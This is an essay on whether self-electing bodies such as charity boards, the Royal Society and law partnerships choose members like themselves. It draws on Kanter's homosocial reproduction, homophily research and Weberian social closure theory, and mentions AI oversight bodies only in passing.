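# Do groups that choose their own members choose people like themselves? Homosocial reproduction, social closure, cultural fit and AI oversight

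## What counts as favouring one's own kind?

A self-electing body is a group whose sitting members choose its new members, or have the decisive say in choosing them. Many charities work this way, as do learned academies, private clubs and, in practice, many company boards. Sociologists have long argued that such groups tend to fill vacancies with people who resemble existing members. Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied managers in a large American company in the 1970s, called this tendency homosocial reproduction. Testing the claim requires defining it carefully, because members can be alike without anyone having preferred similar people, and a group that strongly prefers its own kind can still look quite mixed.

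The most ordinary example is a charity's board of trustees, the mostly unpaid people who are legally responsible for running it. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, publishes a template for charities that want to keep control within a small group. Under this template, *Constitution of a Charitable Incorporated Organisation* (2023), the trustees are the only voting members. In the simplest version, they appoint every trustee after the founding ones by passing a resolution at a trustees' meeting.

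The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, is far larger but follows the same principle. According to the Society's *About elections*, two existing Fellows must nominate each candidate. Committees of specialists then draw up a shortlist, and the Fellows vote on it. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be elected. In 2024, there were about 650 candidates for at most 85 places.

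Shareholders formally elect a company's directors, but where they vote on a list of names that the existing directors drew up, the board has the decisive say and so counts as a group that chooses its own members.

### Choosers, criteria and results

A body is self-electing if its members choose its new members. The term doesn't specify what they look for or who ends up with the seats. People arguing about "old boys' clubs" tend to confuse these three things, usually by inferring what the members looked for from who was chosen.

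The charity template separates who chooses from the criterion for choosing. One part of the appointment clause gives the choice to the trustees, and another requires them to have regard to the skills, knowledge and experience that the charity needs. A charity can also adopt an optional clause that lets an outside organisation appoint some of the trustees. This changes who chooses, but the outside organisation may well look for the same things.

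The Royal Society is an example of the opposite case, where the criterion for membership changed but insiders still chose the new members. Mills (2024), in *Electoral reform*, recounts that Joseph Banks, president from 1778 to 1820, liked to bring in aristocrats as patrons of science without the usual election procedures, which many Fellows resented. Reforms between 1830 and 1846 required more nominators for each candidate, made written certificates compulsory and set a first (soft) limit of 15 new Fellows a year, and the Society became a body of high scientific achievers. The fact that the Society elected its own members was therefore not enough to predict what kind of Fellow it would choose.

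Results depend on more than selection, because members also leave and change. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research on social networks, notes that ties between dissimilar people break up at a higher rate, so a group could admit a mixed intake and still grow uniform as members who differ from the rest leave. People might also come to resemble their colleagues after joining. There is some evidence on this, though it comes from teenagers. Studies that followed them over time in the 1970s found that friends behaved alike mostly because similar people had become friends, and less because friends had influenced each other.

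So a workable definition has to be about the choice itself. A group favours its own kind if its members would have been less likely to choose a candidate had the same person been equally qualified for the seat but less like them. Most of the difficulty in this field arises because nobody can observe this directly, since the less similar version of the candidate does not exist.

### Alike in what?

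Sociologists use the word homophily for the tendency of people to associate with others who resemble them. An old division, which McPherson and colleagues take from a 1954 study of friendship by Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, separates status homophily (likeness in social position, such as race, sex, age, religion, education or occupation) from value homophily (likeness in attitudes and beliefs). For self-electing bodies a slightly finer division is more useful, because different studies measure different things and then use the same word for them:

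- demographic traits, such as sex, ethnicity and age;
- schooling and career, such as a degree from the same university or years in the same profession;
- tastes and manner, such as pastimes, accent and style of conversation;
- values and beliefs, including belief in the body's mission.

An organisation may want one of these and be embarrassed by another. A refugee charity presumably wants trustees who care about refugees, and the Royal Society's stated criterion, a substantial contribution to natural knowledge, almost guarantees that its Fellows will have had similar careers. Neither would defend a preference for people who share its members' accent.

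The trouble is that the four come bundled. People with the same schooling often have similar tastes, and McPherson and colleagues observe that likeness in values often derives from likeness in social position. They make the same point about political views: adults do associate with people of their own politics, but it is unclear whether the politics is doing the work or some other trait that goes with it. A body that selects strictly on one kind of likeness will therefore import some of the others without intending to, and an observer who measures only the others may see a prejudice that no member holds. (The reverse happens too. A requirement about beliefs or experience can be a respectable way of getting people of the right background.)

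### Nine seats

Suppose a body has nine seats, and 80% of its candidate pool (the people who could realistically be chosen for a seat) are of one type, which we can call the majority type. Suppose also that members choose without regard to type, and that the pool is large enough that one appointment does not affect the next. On average, the body will have 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 members of the majority type. The chance that all nine will be of that type is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

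A completely uniform board turns up about once in every eight cases even when members have no preference. If members are twice as likely to pick any given candidate of the majority type as any given candidate of the minority type, each seat goes to the majority type with probability 1.6/1.8, or about 89%. The average number of seats held by that type then rises by less than one, from 7.2 to 8. The chance of a uniform board rises more, to 35%. This is still only about 2.6 times the chance without the bias, so a single uniform board is some evidence of bias, but not much.

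How much depends heavily on the pool:

| Majority type's share of the pool | Chance that all nine are alike, blind choice | Chance that all nine are alike, two-to-one preference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 13% | 35% |
| 90% | 39% | 61% |
| 95% | 63% | 79% |

A uniform board is strong evidence of a preference, or of some other cause besides chance, when the pool is evenly split. If 95% of the pool is of one type, a uniform board is the normal outcome with or without a preference, so it is almost no evidence of one. This is a problem because the boards that attract the most suspicion tend to recruit from the most lopsided pools. A hundred boards provide much better evidence than one. At 80%, blind choice should leave about 13 of them uniform and the two-to-one preference about 35, so the two are easy to tell apart.

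A preference for one's own kind can also go unnoticed. With an evenly split pool, the same two-to-one preference produces on average a board of six and three, which most people would call reasonably diverse. A preference can also be hidden when one group is much larger than the other. The Complexity Science Hub's *New study challenges conventional method for measuring homophily* gives the example of GitHub, a platform for software developers where only 6% of users are women. By the conventional measure, users showed no tendency to follow others of their own gender. The tendency appeared once the researchers Fariba Karimi and Marcos Oliveira adjusted the measure.

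### The pool and what lies beyond it

McPherson and colleagues distinguish baseline homophily, the likeness that the make-up of the pool would produce by itself, from inbreeding homophily, which is any likeness beyond that and has nothing to do with kinship. A national survey they cite found that in the 1990s the median American workplace was 80% white and 34% of workplaces were entirely white. Many workplaces are small enough to be entirely white by chance, since five people drawn at random from an 80% white labour force will all be white a third of the time. Baseline homophily clearly does not fully explain school friendships. In one study, friendships across racial lines were two-thirds as common among third-graders as chance would have made them, and only a tenth as common by middle school.

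McPherson and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading "inbreeding" as "chosen". Their second category includes personal preference, but also the effects of smaller settings inside the population, such as clubs and associations that bring similar people together, and of other traits that go along with the one being measured. An excess over the baseline is therefore not enough to show that anyone preferred similar people.

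Among charity trustees, the measured under-representation of ethnic minorities depends heavily on the baseline. In a survey of 2,194 trustees for the Charity Commission's *Trusteeship* (2025), 8% were from ethnic minorities, compared with 17% of the population aged 16 and over, a gap of nine percentage points. Part of this gap reflects age, because 55% of trustees are 65 or over and the older population of England and Wales is whiter than the younger. The gap is three points among people over 60 and five among those under 60. In the younger group, Black people are slightly over-represented as trustees (7% against 5% of the population), while Asian people are well under-represented (5% against 11%).

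So age explains much of the gap, but trustees may still be favouring their own kind. Boards may be full of older people because retired people have the time for unpaid work, in which case the pool of candidates is itself older. Or older trustees may ask their friends, in which case age is one of the traits on which they favour their own kind, and adjusting for it hides part of that favouritism. The survey gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously, since 29% of trustees had joined because the chair asked them and 24% because another board member did, while 6% had answered an advertisement.

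A self-electing body often influences who is in the pool it chooses from. When the Royal Society's twelve founders met in November 1660, they listed 41 people to invite, all of them "knowne to those present", according to the minutes. Comparing the eventual Fellows with that list might have shown no bias, because the list already consisted of people the founders knew. A similar concern led the modern Society to cut the number of nominators to two in 2001. Mills explains that a larger number might discriminate against women, people in new subjects and people at institutions with few Fellows. Comparing those elected with those nominated would miss any such effect, while comparing them with the whole population would attribute to the Fellows' choices everything that affects who becomes a scientist. The most useful comparison pool is somewhere between the two, though reasonable people can disagree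 about where.

### Designs that can separate them

The most common method is still to compare the people chosen with the eligible pool. This can be informative if the pool is well chosen and the records of candidates' qualifications are good. But if candidates of one type were stronger in a way that members could see and the records don't show, unbiased members will look biased.

Randomly assigning selectors avoids this problem. When a lottery assigns candidates to panels, panels of different composition judge equally good candidates on average. If women do better before panels with more women, or graduates of one university before panels of its graduates, the panel must be the cause. But the method detects only differences between selectors. If the men and women on the panels all prefer men to the same degree, the comparison shows no difference, even though women candidates have lost by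 it. One might call this a shared prejudice rather than a preference for one's own kind. The distinction matters because adding women to such a panel would not help.

In a matched-application study, researchers send out applications that differ in only one detail, such as a name or a hobby, and count the replies. This method fits the definition above most closely because researchers create, on paper, a less similar version of the same candidate. But it only works with bodies that accept applications from strangers, and the charity survey suggests that it could cover only a small part of recruitment by self-electing bodies.

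Another approach is to test whether people favour others like themselves more when they have more room to choose. Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013), in *Discretion Within Constraint*, did this with the e-mail records of thousands of employees at a large information technology firm. They separated "choice" homophily, which comes from preference, from "induced" homophily, which comes from being surrounded by similar people. They reasoned that someone who writes to another business unit usually needs one particular person there, whereas within their own unit several colleagues could help equally well, so the sender can pick. People of the same gender e-mailed each other at a higher rate within business units, job functions and offices than across them, and the effect was strongest in the large ones, where there were more people to pick from. Choosing whom to e-mail matters much less than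 choosing a board member, but if the reasoning carries over, preferences should show most where a body has many candidates who all meet its criterion, and 650 candidates for 85 places may be such a case.

### Does likeness cause liking?

Psychologists have used experiments to study one part of this question, whether shared attitudes make people like each other more. In work collected in *The Attraction Paradigm* (1971), Donn Byrne had people fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and later showed them one that a stranger had supposedly completed. Byrne had actually filled it in himself, so that it agreed with the participant's answers on a set proportion of the items. The higher the proportion, the more the participant expected to like the stranger. Because Byrne controlled the agreement, neither the make-up of the candidate pool nor any hidden merit can explain the result.

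*Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction had a correlation of 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both are large effects for social psychology. Actual similarity had the largest effect when two people had not interacted, a smaller effect after even a short interaction, and no significant effect in existing relationships, whereas perceived similarity predicted attraction at every stage.

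Members of a self-electing body who judge a stranger from a file are in a situation close to Byrne's set-up, so actual similarity should matter a good deal. If they pick an old colleague instead, they are in an existing relationship, where liking goes with the belief that the other person is similar. That belief may be false, and may even come from the liking. McPherson and colleagues report that people tend to assume their friends agree with them, partly because friends do not discuss the matters on which they differ. A board might therefore appoint someone its members wrongly believed to be like them, and a researcher who compared their biographies would find no sign of a preference.

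Participants in a laboratory also lose nothing by liking a stranger, whereas a board has to work with an incompetent member for years. The experiments therefore show that people are drawn to those like themselves, but not how often this determines who is appointed. The question arises for AI because some of the groups with formal power to supervise the developers of advanced AI, or to appoint their supervisors, choose their own successors.

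## Why did Kanter expect managers to promote people like themselves?

Kanter argued that managers' work is so hard to judge that their superiors have to rely on trust, and that people find it easiest to trust someone with a similar social background. This explanation does not depend on managers liking people who resemble them. She set it out in *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), a detailed study of one large American company.

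She gave the company a false name, Industrial Supply Corporation, or Indsco. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, she studied every level of it, from clerks and secretaries to executives. Brewis and Pecis (2019), in *Rosabeth Moss Kanter*, say she chose Indsco partly for its size and influence and partly because it claimed to be socially conscious. That made it useful to study, since open hostility to women is perhaps a less likely explanation there than elsewhere. She described in detail how people in particular roles (the manager, the secretary, the manager's wife) behaved, and worked out what each role allowed them to do.

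### From uncertainty to likeness

*Race, Gender, and Workplace Power* (Elliott and Smith, 2004) closely summarises Kanter's argument, which starts from the nature of managers' work. Anyone can count the letters a typist finishes in a day, but senior managers deal with questions where it is unclear which methods will achieve which goals, or even what would count as doing the job well. They also depend on one another, so they have to exchange information about these questions quickly and accurately.

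A superior therefore cannot write down rules for such a job and check afterwards whether the manager followed them. He has to leave much to the manager's discretion, so he needs to choose someone he trusts. Kanter thought that people who are socially alike communicate more easily and find each other more predictable. Choosing someone similar also spares the superior the strain of dealing with people who are different. This doesn't require ill will, since a manager could believe that women are just as able as men and still worry that he and a woman would misread each other in a crisis.

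"Reproduction" in Kanter's term means that each generation of managers recreates the social characteristics of the one before. Elliott and Smith trace the idea to the sociologist Wilbert Moore, who wrote in 1962 of "bureaucratic kinship systems".

Managers who promote people like themselves can easily conclude that the practice works. If managers of similar background work together smoothly, they will tend to credit the way they were selected, and nobody finds out how the people they passed over would have done. Kanter described a related feedback loop at Indsco. Women there generally preferred men as leaders, although she found no substantive difference in how men and women led. She thought these women were choosing the leaders more likely to succeed, because men had better access to opportunities. Women managers had less power and more people watching them, which inclined them to supervise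 their own staff closely. This reinforced the stereotype of the mean and bossy woman, which gave people another reason to prefer a man.

### Why she blamed the job

Kanter argued that people's roles shape how they behave, while other writers of the time discussed whether differences between men and women were the root of inequality at work. She thought the image of the ideal manager comes from the problems managers face, and has little to do with what men are like or what the tasks require.

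On this account, replacing prejudiced managers would not solve the problem, because the new managers would face the same uncertainty and look for the same reassurance. If they were women, they would be expected to favour women.

It also makes the theory testable. The preference should be stronger where work is harder to measure and where the people choosing have more discretion. Both increase with rank, so the preference should be strongest near the top.

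Economists and sociologists have a rival theory, statistical discrimination, that makes some of the same predictions. In this theory, employers who know little about a candidate treat race or sex as a rough guide to productivity, so discrimination should also increase with uncertainty. The two theories make different predictions when a woman does the choosing. If she relies on a belief that men are more committed to their work, she will promote men, whereas Kanter's theory implies that she will promote women. So a good test needs to record who made the choice as well as who got the job.

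### Who rises under whom

Elliott and Smith came fairly close to such a test. They used a survey of employees in Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles from 1992 to 1994, with 3,480 people in their main analysis. They classed respondents as workers, supervisors (who oversaw someone else) or managers (who could also influence pay, or hire and fire). Respondents reported the race and sex of their immediate superior, and Elliott and Smith counted the superior as similar only if both matched the respondent's.

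Among white men who had recently changed jobs, the odds of being a manager instead of a supervisor were about twice as high under a white male superior as under anyone else. There was no significant effect one step lower, between workers and supervisors. Kanter's theory predicts this pattern. The analysis covered 442 white men, and the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from 1.03 to about 4 times the odds.

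The survey also suggests that white men would gain the most even if everyone favoured people of their own race and sex equally, because white men held most of the posts that let people do favours. Among white men, 71% worked under someone of their own race and sex, compared with 44% of white women, 26% of black men, 26% of black women and 14% of Latinas.

Elliott and Smith conclude that most groups rise in this way and differ mainly in their opportunity to do so. This finding would strongly support Kanter if the evidence were firmer.

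They base this conclusion on finding no significant difference between white men and black men, Latinos or black women in how much a similar superior helped. But in the equation for black and white men, the coefficient for a similar superior is 0.757 for white men, and the estimated difference for black men is −0.765, so the estimated effect for black men is about zero. The difference has a standard error of 0.623, so the data are compatible both with black men gaining as much as white men and with their gaining nothing.

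White women fit the theory less well. They were three times as likely as white men to become managers under a superior unlike themselves, and 86% of those superiors were white men. This may be partly because the measure treats a white man and a white woman as dissimilar even if they went to the same university and live on the same street.

If likeness mattered more at each step up, every other group should also fall further behind white men at higher ranks. In the raw figures, every group except white women clearly did. After Elliott and Smith adjusted for education, experience and type of workplace, only black women still did. Their odds of being supervisors instead of workers were 0.96 times white men's, but their odds of being managers instead of supervisors were 0.43 times white men's. As with the ages of charity trustees, such adjustments can hide some favouritism, because favouritism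 may have affected who got the experience.

Black women also provide the survey's best evidence that trust matters separately from likeness. Having a contact who vouched for or hired them raised their odds of moving from supervisor to manager by 500%. The contacts were most often black men, and three-quarters of these men were friends or relatives. Someone who already knows a candidate well may have less need to judge her by her sex.

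Elliott and Smith acknowledge that they cannot fully separate superiors' preference for similar candidates from segregation, which may leave superiors with only similar candidates to choose from. They also had to assume that the superior had some say in the appointment. They left out people with no superior, so their evidence does not cover the top of organizations, where Kanter expected the effect to be strongest.

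Kanter's explanation is also harder to apply to self-electing bodies, because their members choose colleagues, not subordinates. Elliott and Smith found that white men's advantage disappeared when they looked at similarity to co-workers instead of superiors, though I wouldn't put much weight on this.

But the co-worker measure was crude. The survey asked only about the race of most people doing the same work, and Elliott and Smith inferred the co-workers' sex from census figures for the occupation in that city.

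### Promotion in law firms

Law firm partners choose new partners, so a partnership is much closer to a self-electing body than an ordinary workplace is. *Unpacking the Drivers of Gender Disparities in Promotion to Law Firm Partnership*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that women join elite professional firms in roughly the same numbers as men but typically make up less than a quarter of the firms' leaders.

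The sociologist Elizabeth Gorman has studied how gender influences hiring and promotion in law firms. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Gender Influences Law Firm Hiring, Promotion, Sociology Professor Says*, she pointed out that women had recently had higher average law-school grades than men, though she accepted that abilities might diverge by the time partners decide whom to promote. She distinguished two biases that could affect partners. One is in-group preference, since people in laboratory studies tend to find members of their own group more trustworthy and cooperative. The other comes from schemas, which are ready-made expectations about a category of people. In-group preference is close to Kanter's mechanism, while schemas could lead even women partners to favour men.

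Kmec and Gorman, in *Hierarchical Rank and Women's Organizational Mobility*, found that women's disadvantage in American corporate law firms grew with rank for internal promotions but not for outside hires.

The result for promotions fits Kanter's argument. The result for outside hires is harder to explain, because a senior post involves the same uncertain work whoever fills it, and a firm usually knows less about an outsider. Senior outsiders may arrive with a public record of clients and cases, so the firm has to take less on trust. Internal promotion may also depend more on sponsors, which would make personal ties matter more. Rank is also only an indirect measure of uncertainty. Senior posts bring more money and status too, and either could give partners a reason to keep those posts for people like themselves.

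### Discretion without promotion

The e-mail study by Kleinbaum and colleagues is relevant to what Kanter predicted about discretion, because people favoured their own gender most where they had the most choice of whom to write to. Overall, two people of the same gender exchanged 24% more e-mails than a man and a woman in otherwise similar positions. Sharing a business unit amplified this effect by 22%, and sharing an office amplified it by 71%.

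The results differ for women and men. Pairs of women exchanged 62% more e-mails than mixed pairs, while pairs of men exchanged no more than mixed pairs. Men made up 69.9% of the workforce and 69.9% of the average man's contacts. Men favoured other men by 60% within the same office, but across business units they wrote to other men 11% less than to women.

If men at this company had been sticking together as Kanter described, their e-mail should have shown more sign of it. Kleinbaum and colleagues suggest that women may write to each other because men exclude them, which would support part of Kanter's account, or that women may simply collaborate more widely. They cannot tell which is right because they could not read the messages. E-mail also doesn't show whom a manager would trust with a senior post, and a man who often writes to women might still promote a male friend.

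### Being one of the few

Kanter also asked what happens to the people who get in despite being different. She called a group skewed if one kind of person makes up about 15% or less of it, and called those few people tokens. On a board of nine, one woman (11%) would be a token, while two (22%) would make the board tilted, Kanter's term for a group with a minority of roughly 20% to 35%.

She described three effects on tokens. They are more visible, so they are under more pressure to perform. The majority becomes more conscious of what its members have in common and exaggerates it. At Indsco, men made a show of camaraderie and prowess when a few women were present, and tested the women's loyalty. The majority also pushes tokens into familiar roles, such as the mother, the seductress or the pet.

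According to The Independent, when a token woman makes a mistake, people take her as representative of all women, but when she succeeds, they call her exceptional. This would help homosocial reproduction continue, because her failures count against the next woman while her successes do not help. Kanter also observed that some tokens copy the majority's traits to attract less attention. In that case, a group may gain a member who looks different but acts like the rest.

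Kanter thought that these effects came from rarity and had little to do with being a woman, but later research mostly contradicted her. Yoder reviewed the evidence in 1991 and concluded that the effects occur only for token women in occupations considered inappropriate for their gender. Brewis and Pecis cite two other studies, from 1985 and 1991, in which token men did not experience the same effects. So rarity seems to matter mainly when the few also belong to a group with lower standing in that line of work, and a lone economist among eight engineers may be quite comfortable.

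### What one company cannot show

Studying Indsco helped Kanter develop her theory, but the company was a poor place to test it. She could not compare Indsco with a company where performance was easier to measure, so she could not show that uncertainty made managers favor people like themselves. And because men held nearly all the powerful posts, a preference for similar people and a preference for men would have produced the same appointments. Some women preferred male bosses, which suggests that a preference for men existed too, whatever its origin.

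Brewis and Pecis argue, more basically, that Kanter paid too little attention to power as a struggle over whose qualities an organisation values, and that workplaces reward masculine traits whatever the proportions of men and women. The remedy depends on why managers choose similar people. If they do so because they cannot judge performance, better ways of judging it should weaken the preference. If they do so because their own group benefits, they may resist better measures, or choose ones on which people like themselves do well.

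## How does a group gain by keeping others out?

Kanter's managers preferred people like themselves because they could not tell who would do well. In an older explanation, members may keep out even an outsider they know could do the job, because their own places are worth more when few people can get one. Sociologists call this social closure, in which a group restricts access to its advantages by making some trait a condition of entry. The German sociologist Max Weber introduced the idea in the early twentieth century, and Frank Parkin and Raymond Murphy developed it into a fuller theory in the 1970s and 1980s.

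### When members want newcomers

Weber (1947) calls a social relationship open if its rules let in anyone who wants to take part and is able to. It is closed to the extent that its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. These definitions come from *Open and Closed Relationships*, a few pages in the English translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*.

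Members have an interest in keeping their group open if they expect newcomers to improve their own situation, and in closing it if they expect to do better from a monopoly. If members share income equally, for example, they gain from a newcomer only if the newcomer brings in more than the present average. Weber gives no figures, but suppose nine people share £900,000 a year, so that each gets £100,000. A tenth who would bring in another £120,000 raises everyone's share to £102,000, so the nine should welcome her. If the tenth would bring in only £60,000, each share falls to £96,000. The nine then lose by admitting him, even though the group as a whole would have more money and he might earn far less elsewhere.

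This may be why groups often expand at first and later become exclusive. Weber saw this tendency in the guilds and in the democratic city-states of antiquity and the Middle Ages. At times they sought more members to make their power more secure, and at other times they restricted membership to protect the value of their monopoly. Monastic orders and religious sects also often restricted membership once they had stopped looking for converts. The Royal Society, which first limited its intake in the nineteenth century, roughly fits the pattern, but a single academy is weak evidence for it.

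Weber thought of closure as a matter of degree. His list of entry conditions includes qualifying tests, a period of probation, buying a share, election by ballot, birth, and achievements open to anyone. Unlike most of these conditions, a ballot doesn't specify what an outsider would need to do to get in. Members can vote against her for different reasons and don't have to explain them.

He also noticed that a closed group becomes open to outsiders again if members may sell or give their places to whomever they like, unless the existing members have to approve each newcomer. Self-electing bodies have this power of approval by definition, so they are well placed to stay closed if their members want to.

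Closure can also continue inside a group. Weber's stock exchange brokers shut out everyone else but compete freely with one another. Other groups reserve particular advantages for particular members, sometimes for life. A board could therefore admit an outsider but keep the chair and the important committees for its longer-serving members, which a count of seats would not show.

### Three motives, usually mixed

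Weber names three main motives for closing a group. The first is to maintain quality, often combined with an interest in prestige and the honour, or even profit, it brings. His examples include monastic orders, the Puritans and craft guilds. The second is scarcity of the goods members consume, as in a village that lives off its own land. The third is scarcity of opportunities to earn, as in a trade monopoly.

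Guilds appear in Weber's examples of both the first motive and the third, which fits his claim that the quality motive usually goes together with one of the other two. A guild that made apprentices train for years could turn out better shoes and also keep the number of shoemakers down.

Some closure has little to do with gain. Weber says that families tend to close out of tradition and relations of personal loyalty out of emotion, while groups with an explicit religious creed usually close out of commitment to their values. A board of old friends may stay closed because its members enjoy each other's company, and a campaigning charity may stay closed because its members believe in the cause. Weber's typical case of closure for advantage is the economic monopoly, and later theory concentrated on closure of this kind.

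### Parkin's two directions

Parkin, a British sociologist, based a theory of class on closure in *Marxism and Class Theory: A Bourgeois Critique* (1979). He described closure as the process by which groups try to maximise their rewards by restricting access to "a limited circle of eligibles" (quoted in Mackert, *Social Life as Collective Struggle*, 2021). Parkin treated ownership of factories and land, which Marxists mostly used to explain privilege, as one of several means of closure. Professional qualifications were another.

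Parkin distinguished two forms of social closure. In exclusion, a group protects its advantages by shutting out people below it. In usurpation, the people below try to win a share of what the group holds. Excluders can usually rely on the law, because the state enforces property rights and professional licences. Usurpers depend more on strikes, demonstrations and other public mobilisation, and Parkin observed that the legal limits on protest keep changing.

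Tholen (2016), in *Symbolic closure*, notes that in Parkin's account a group can exclude those below it while usurping the power of those above. A closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members, takes some control from the employer and also keeps other workers out. Members of a self-electing body could similarly demand more independence from a government or from shareholders while refusing seats to junior people in their own field.

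Parkin also distinguished two kinds of entry criteria. Collectivist criteria exclude a whole category of people, for example by race, religion or birth. Individualist criteria, such as examinations and degrees, are applied to each person separately. Tholen describes a shift from collectivist to individualist criteria. Weber had anticipated this shift when he compared the modern educational certificate to the old test of noble ancestry.

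Individualist criteria such as examinations are fairer than criteria based on descent in one respect, since a shoemaker's child can pass an examination. But well-off parents can still pass on privilege by paying for better schools and coaching. Individualist criteria may also make exclusion more stable. Christian (2019), in *Weber and Social Closure*, argues that people are less likely to question how a society distributes jobs if they believe its criteria reward hard work. People who each fail a demanding examination may also find it harder to organise than Catholics excluded because of their religion, who all have the same grievance.

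### Why the newcomers would be alike

Closure theory explains fairly directly why a group would limit its numbers, but less directly why the people it admits should resemble its members. Many self-electing bodies have a fixed number of seats. When one falls vacant, the members can't increase their share by rejecting a candidate of one type, because someone else will take the seat.

Shutting others out may lead a group to choose similar people because of the criterion it uses. Weber thought that a group could use almost any trait to exclude others, including race, language, religion and social origin. But members are unlikely to choose a trait that they lack themselves. A criterion suits them if they all meet it and most outsiders do not, and anyone who meets it will be like them in at least that respect. The group can therefore end up choosing similar people even if no member finds such people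 more trustworthy or pleasant.

Members may also care about a wider group to which they belong. If engineers on a board want engineers to keep their influence, they gain when another engineer takes the empty seat, even if their own pay stays the same. Members may also worry about how a newcomer will vote. Someone who owes nothing to the present arrangement could try to open it up, so members who benefit from it have a reason to choose someone who benefits too. Here they are looking for someone with similar interests. Background is only a rough guide to those, so a rich outsider from an unfamiliar country may be a safer choice than a neighbour who wants reform.

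### Which rules depend on which

In *Social Closure* (1988), Murphy looked for what apparently different kinds of domination have in common, such as domination by owners of private property and by the Communist Party. Parkin had listed several means of closure, and Murphy ranked them. In his ranking, a society's principal form of closure is the one that does most to determine who gets power and resources, and it is backed by the law and ultimately by force. In capitalist societies this is private property, and in the Soviet Union it was membership of the Party. Derivative forms depend on the principal one. For example, an employer can insist on a degree because the employer owns or controls the firm.

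The ranking helps locate the power behind a self-electing body. Directors may decide in practice who joins a company's board, but a shareholder with enough votes can replace them, so their control is derivative. A charity whose trustees are its only voting members has no owner who could replace them. Outsiders who want to open up the company's board can try to persuade its shareholders, but with the charity they would have to persuade the trustees themselves or turn to the law or the regulator.

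Critics doubted that closure could support a whole theory of class. Barbalet (1982), in *Social closure in class analysis*, finds four parts of Parkin's account wanting: the direct link he draws between class formation and power, his account of exploitation, his use of the same concepts for divisions within classes and between them, and his attempt to treat class and communal divisions together. (Communal divisions are those of race, religion and the like.)

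The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised related objections in his review for the London Review of Books, *Marxism and Class Theory*. Parkin identified classes by what they do, so a class counts as dominant because it excludes others. Cohen thought the reverse, that a dominant class can exclude others because it already holds a privileged position. He also argued that we can't tell exclusion from usurpation until we know which group is above the other. Parkin's example was the white working class of South Africa, which shut out black workers instead of opposing its employers. Cohen replied that white workers could do this only because South African society already contained a class of people with far fewer rights.

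This objection is much weaker when applied to a self-electing body. The body's constitution establishes who holds the seats and what powers they carry before anyone is excluded, so the structure that Cohen found missing is written down. Barbalet objected to Parkin's use of one set of concepts both within and between classes, but that may even help here, because many of the people a board passes over belong to the same class as its members.

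Cohen also objected to treating race and property as equivalent means of closure, because property is itself a privilege, while racism is primarily a way of protecting one. That seems right, and the same distinction applies to groups that choose their own members. A seat in the group is the privilege and the entry criterion protects it, so members who drop one criterion still have their seats and can adopt another.

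Cohen thought that "usurpationary closure" was a contradiction in terms, because usurpers attack restrictions and closure imposes them. The closed shop is a partial answer, since it does both. Mackert gives a different reason for studying closure among the excluded, which is that people have to draw a boundary around themselves before they can act as a group. He faults both Parkin and Murphy for taking this step for granted. He draws on Gertrude Neuwirth's 1969 study of Black neighbourhoods in American cities, in which she argued that the white community actively prevented residents from organising in this way. But even if usurpers must first form a closed group, that doesn't make a strike or a march a kind of closure, and Parkin might have done better to choose another word.

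Mackert's point matters for self-electing bodies because the people they pass over may never learn that anyone considered them. These people don't know who else was passed over, so they have no obvious way to form a group. A secret shortlist could therefore prevent usurpation even if nobody intended it to.

### Where closure theory and Kanter disagree

Both theories can explain why a group's new members resemble its old ones, so we cannot tell from the resemblance alone which is right. But they predict different responses to a change in circumstances.

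| Change | If Kanter is right | If closure theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| The seat's rewards fall, but the work stays the same | Members go on preferring similar people, because they still need someone they can trust | Members have less to protect, so the preference weakens |
| Performance becomes easy to measure | The preference weakens, because members rely less on trust | Members resist the measure or find another criterion that favours their group |
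| Excluded groups organise | Little changes, unless members come to trust the outsiders more or less | Members concede some seats, or adopt a criterion that is harder to attack |

Charity trusteeships may not be a good test of the first prediction. Most trustees are unpaid, yet the chair or another board member had asked many of those in the Charity Commission's survey to join. If money were the only reward, this would support Kanter, assuming people ask others like themselves. But Weber allowed for satisfactions that were "spiritual or material", and a trustee may value honour or influence over a cause. Including these rewards makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a defender can find some reward in almost any position.

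A better test would use a change in rewards that the members did not choose, such as a new law that cut directors' pay without changing their duties. Researchers would also have to check who was still willing to serve. If only rich people could afford to, the board might become more uniform because its candidate pool had shrunk, whatever its members preferred.

Measurement gives a sharper contrast if the measure is good and outsiders do well on it. But members may have honest reasons to resist a measure. It can miss much of what makes someone good at a senior job, and people who know the job well may be the first to notice.

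If excluded groups organise and a board then appoints some of their members, closure theory can easily explain the appointments as a concession to pressure. But if the campaign also brought the two sides into contact, the board may have learned to trust people it had previously found hard to read. Knowing whether the board kept appointing such people after the pressure stopped would help distinguish these explanations. Kanter's theory allows for continued appointments if trust has grown, while closure theory predicts a return to old habits unless the outsiders now have enough power to prevent it.

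The two mechanisms can also work together. If nobody can measure performance, nobody can show that a rejected candidate would have done better than the one chosen. Members who want to protect their privileges can then exclude people with little risk that anyone will prove their motive, and they may sincerely believe that they chose on merit.

### Standards or privilege?

Weber's quality motive makes closure hard to judge from outside, because a rule that protects standards can also protect privilege. Suppose a body requires ten years' experience in the field. This may keep out people who would make serious mistakes, but it also keeps out anyone who could not get a job in the field ten years ago, and it makes the present members' experience more valuable. An observer can't tell from the rule whether the members meant to protect standards, their own privilege, or both.

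Requiring several nominators for election to the Royal Society can likewise keep out both aristocrats who have done no scientific work and good scientists whom few Fellows know. So the Society may have been right both to raise the number required in the nineteenth century and to cut it in 2001.

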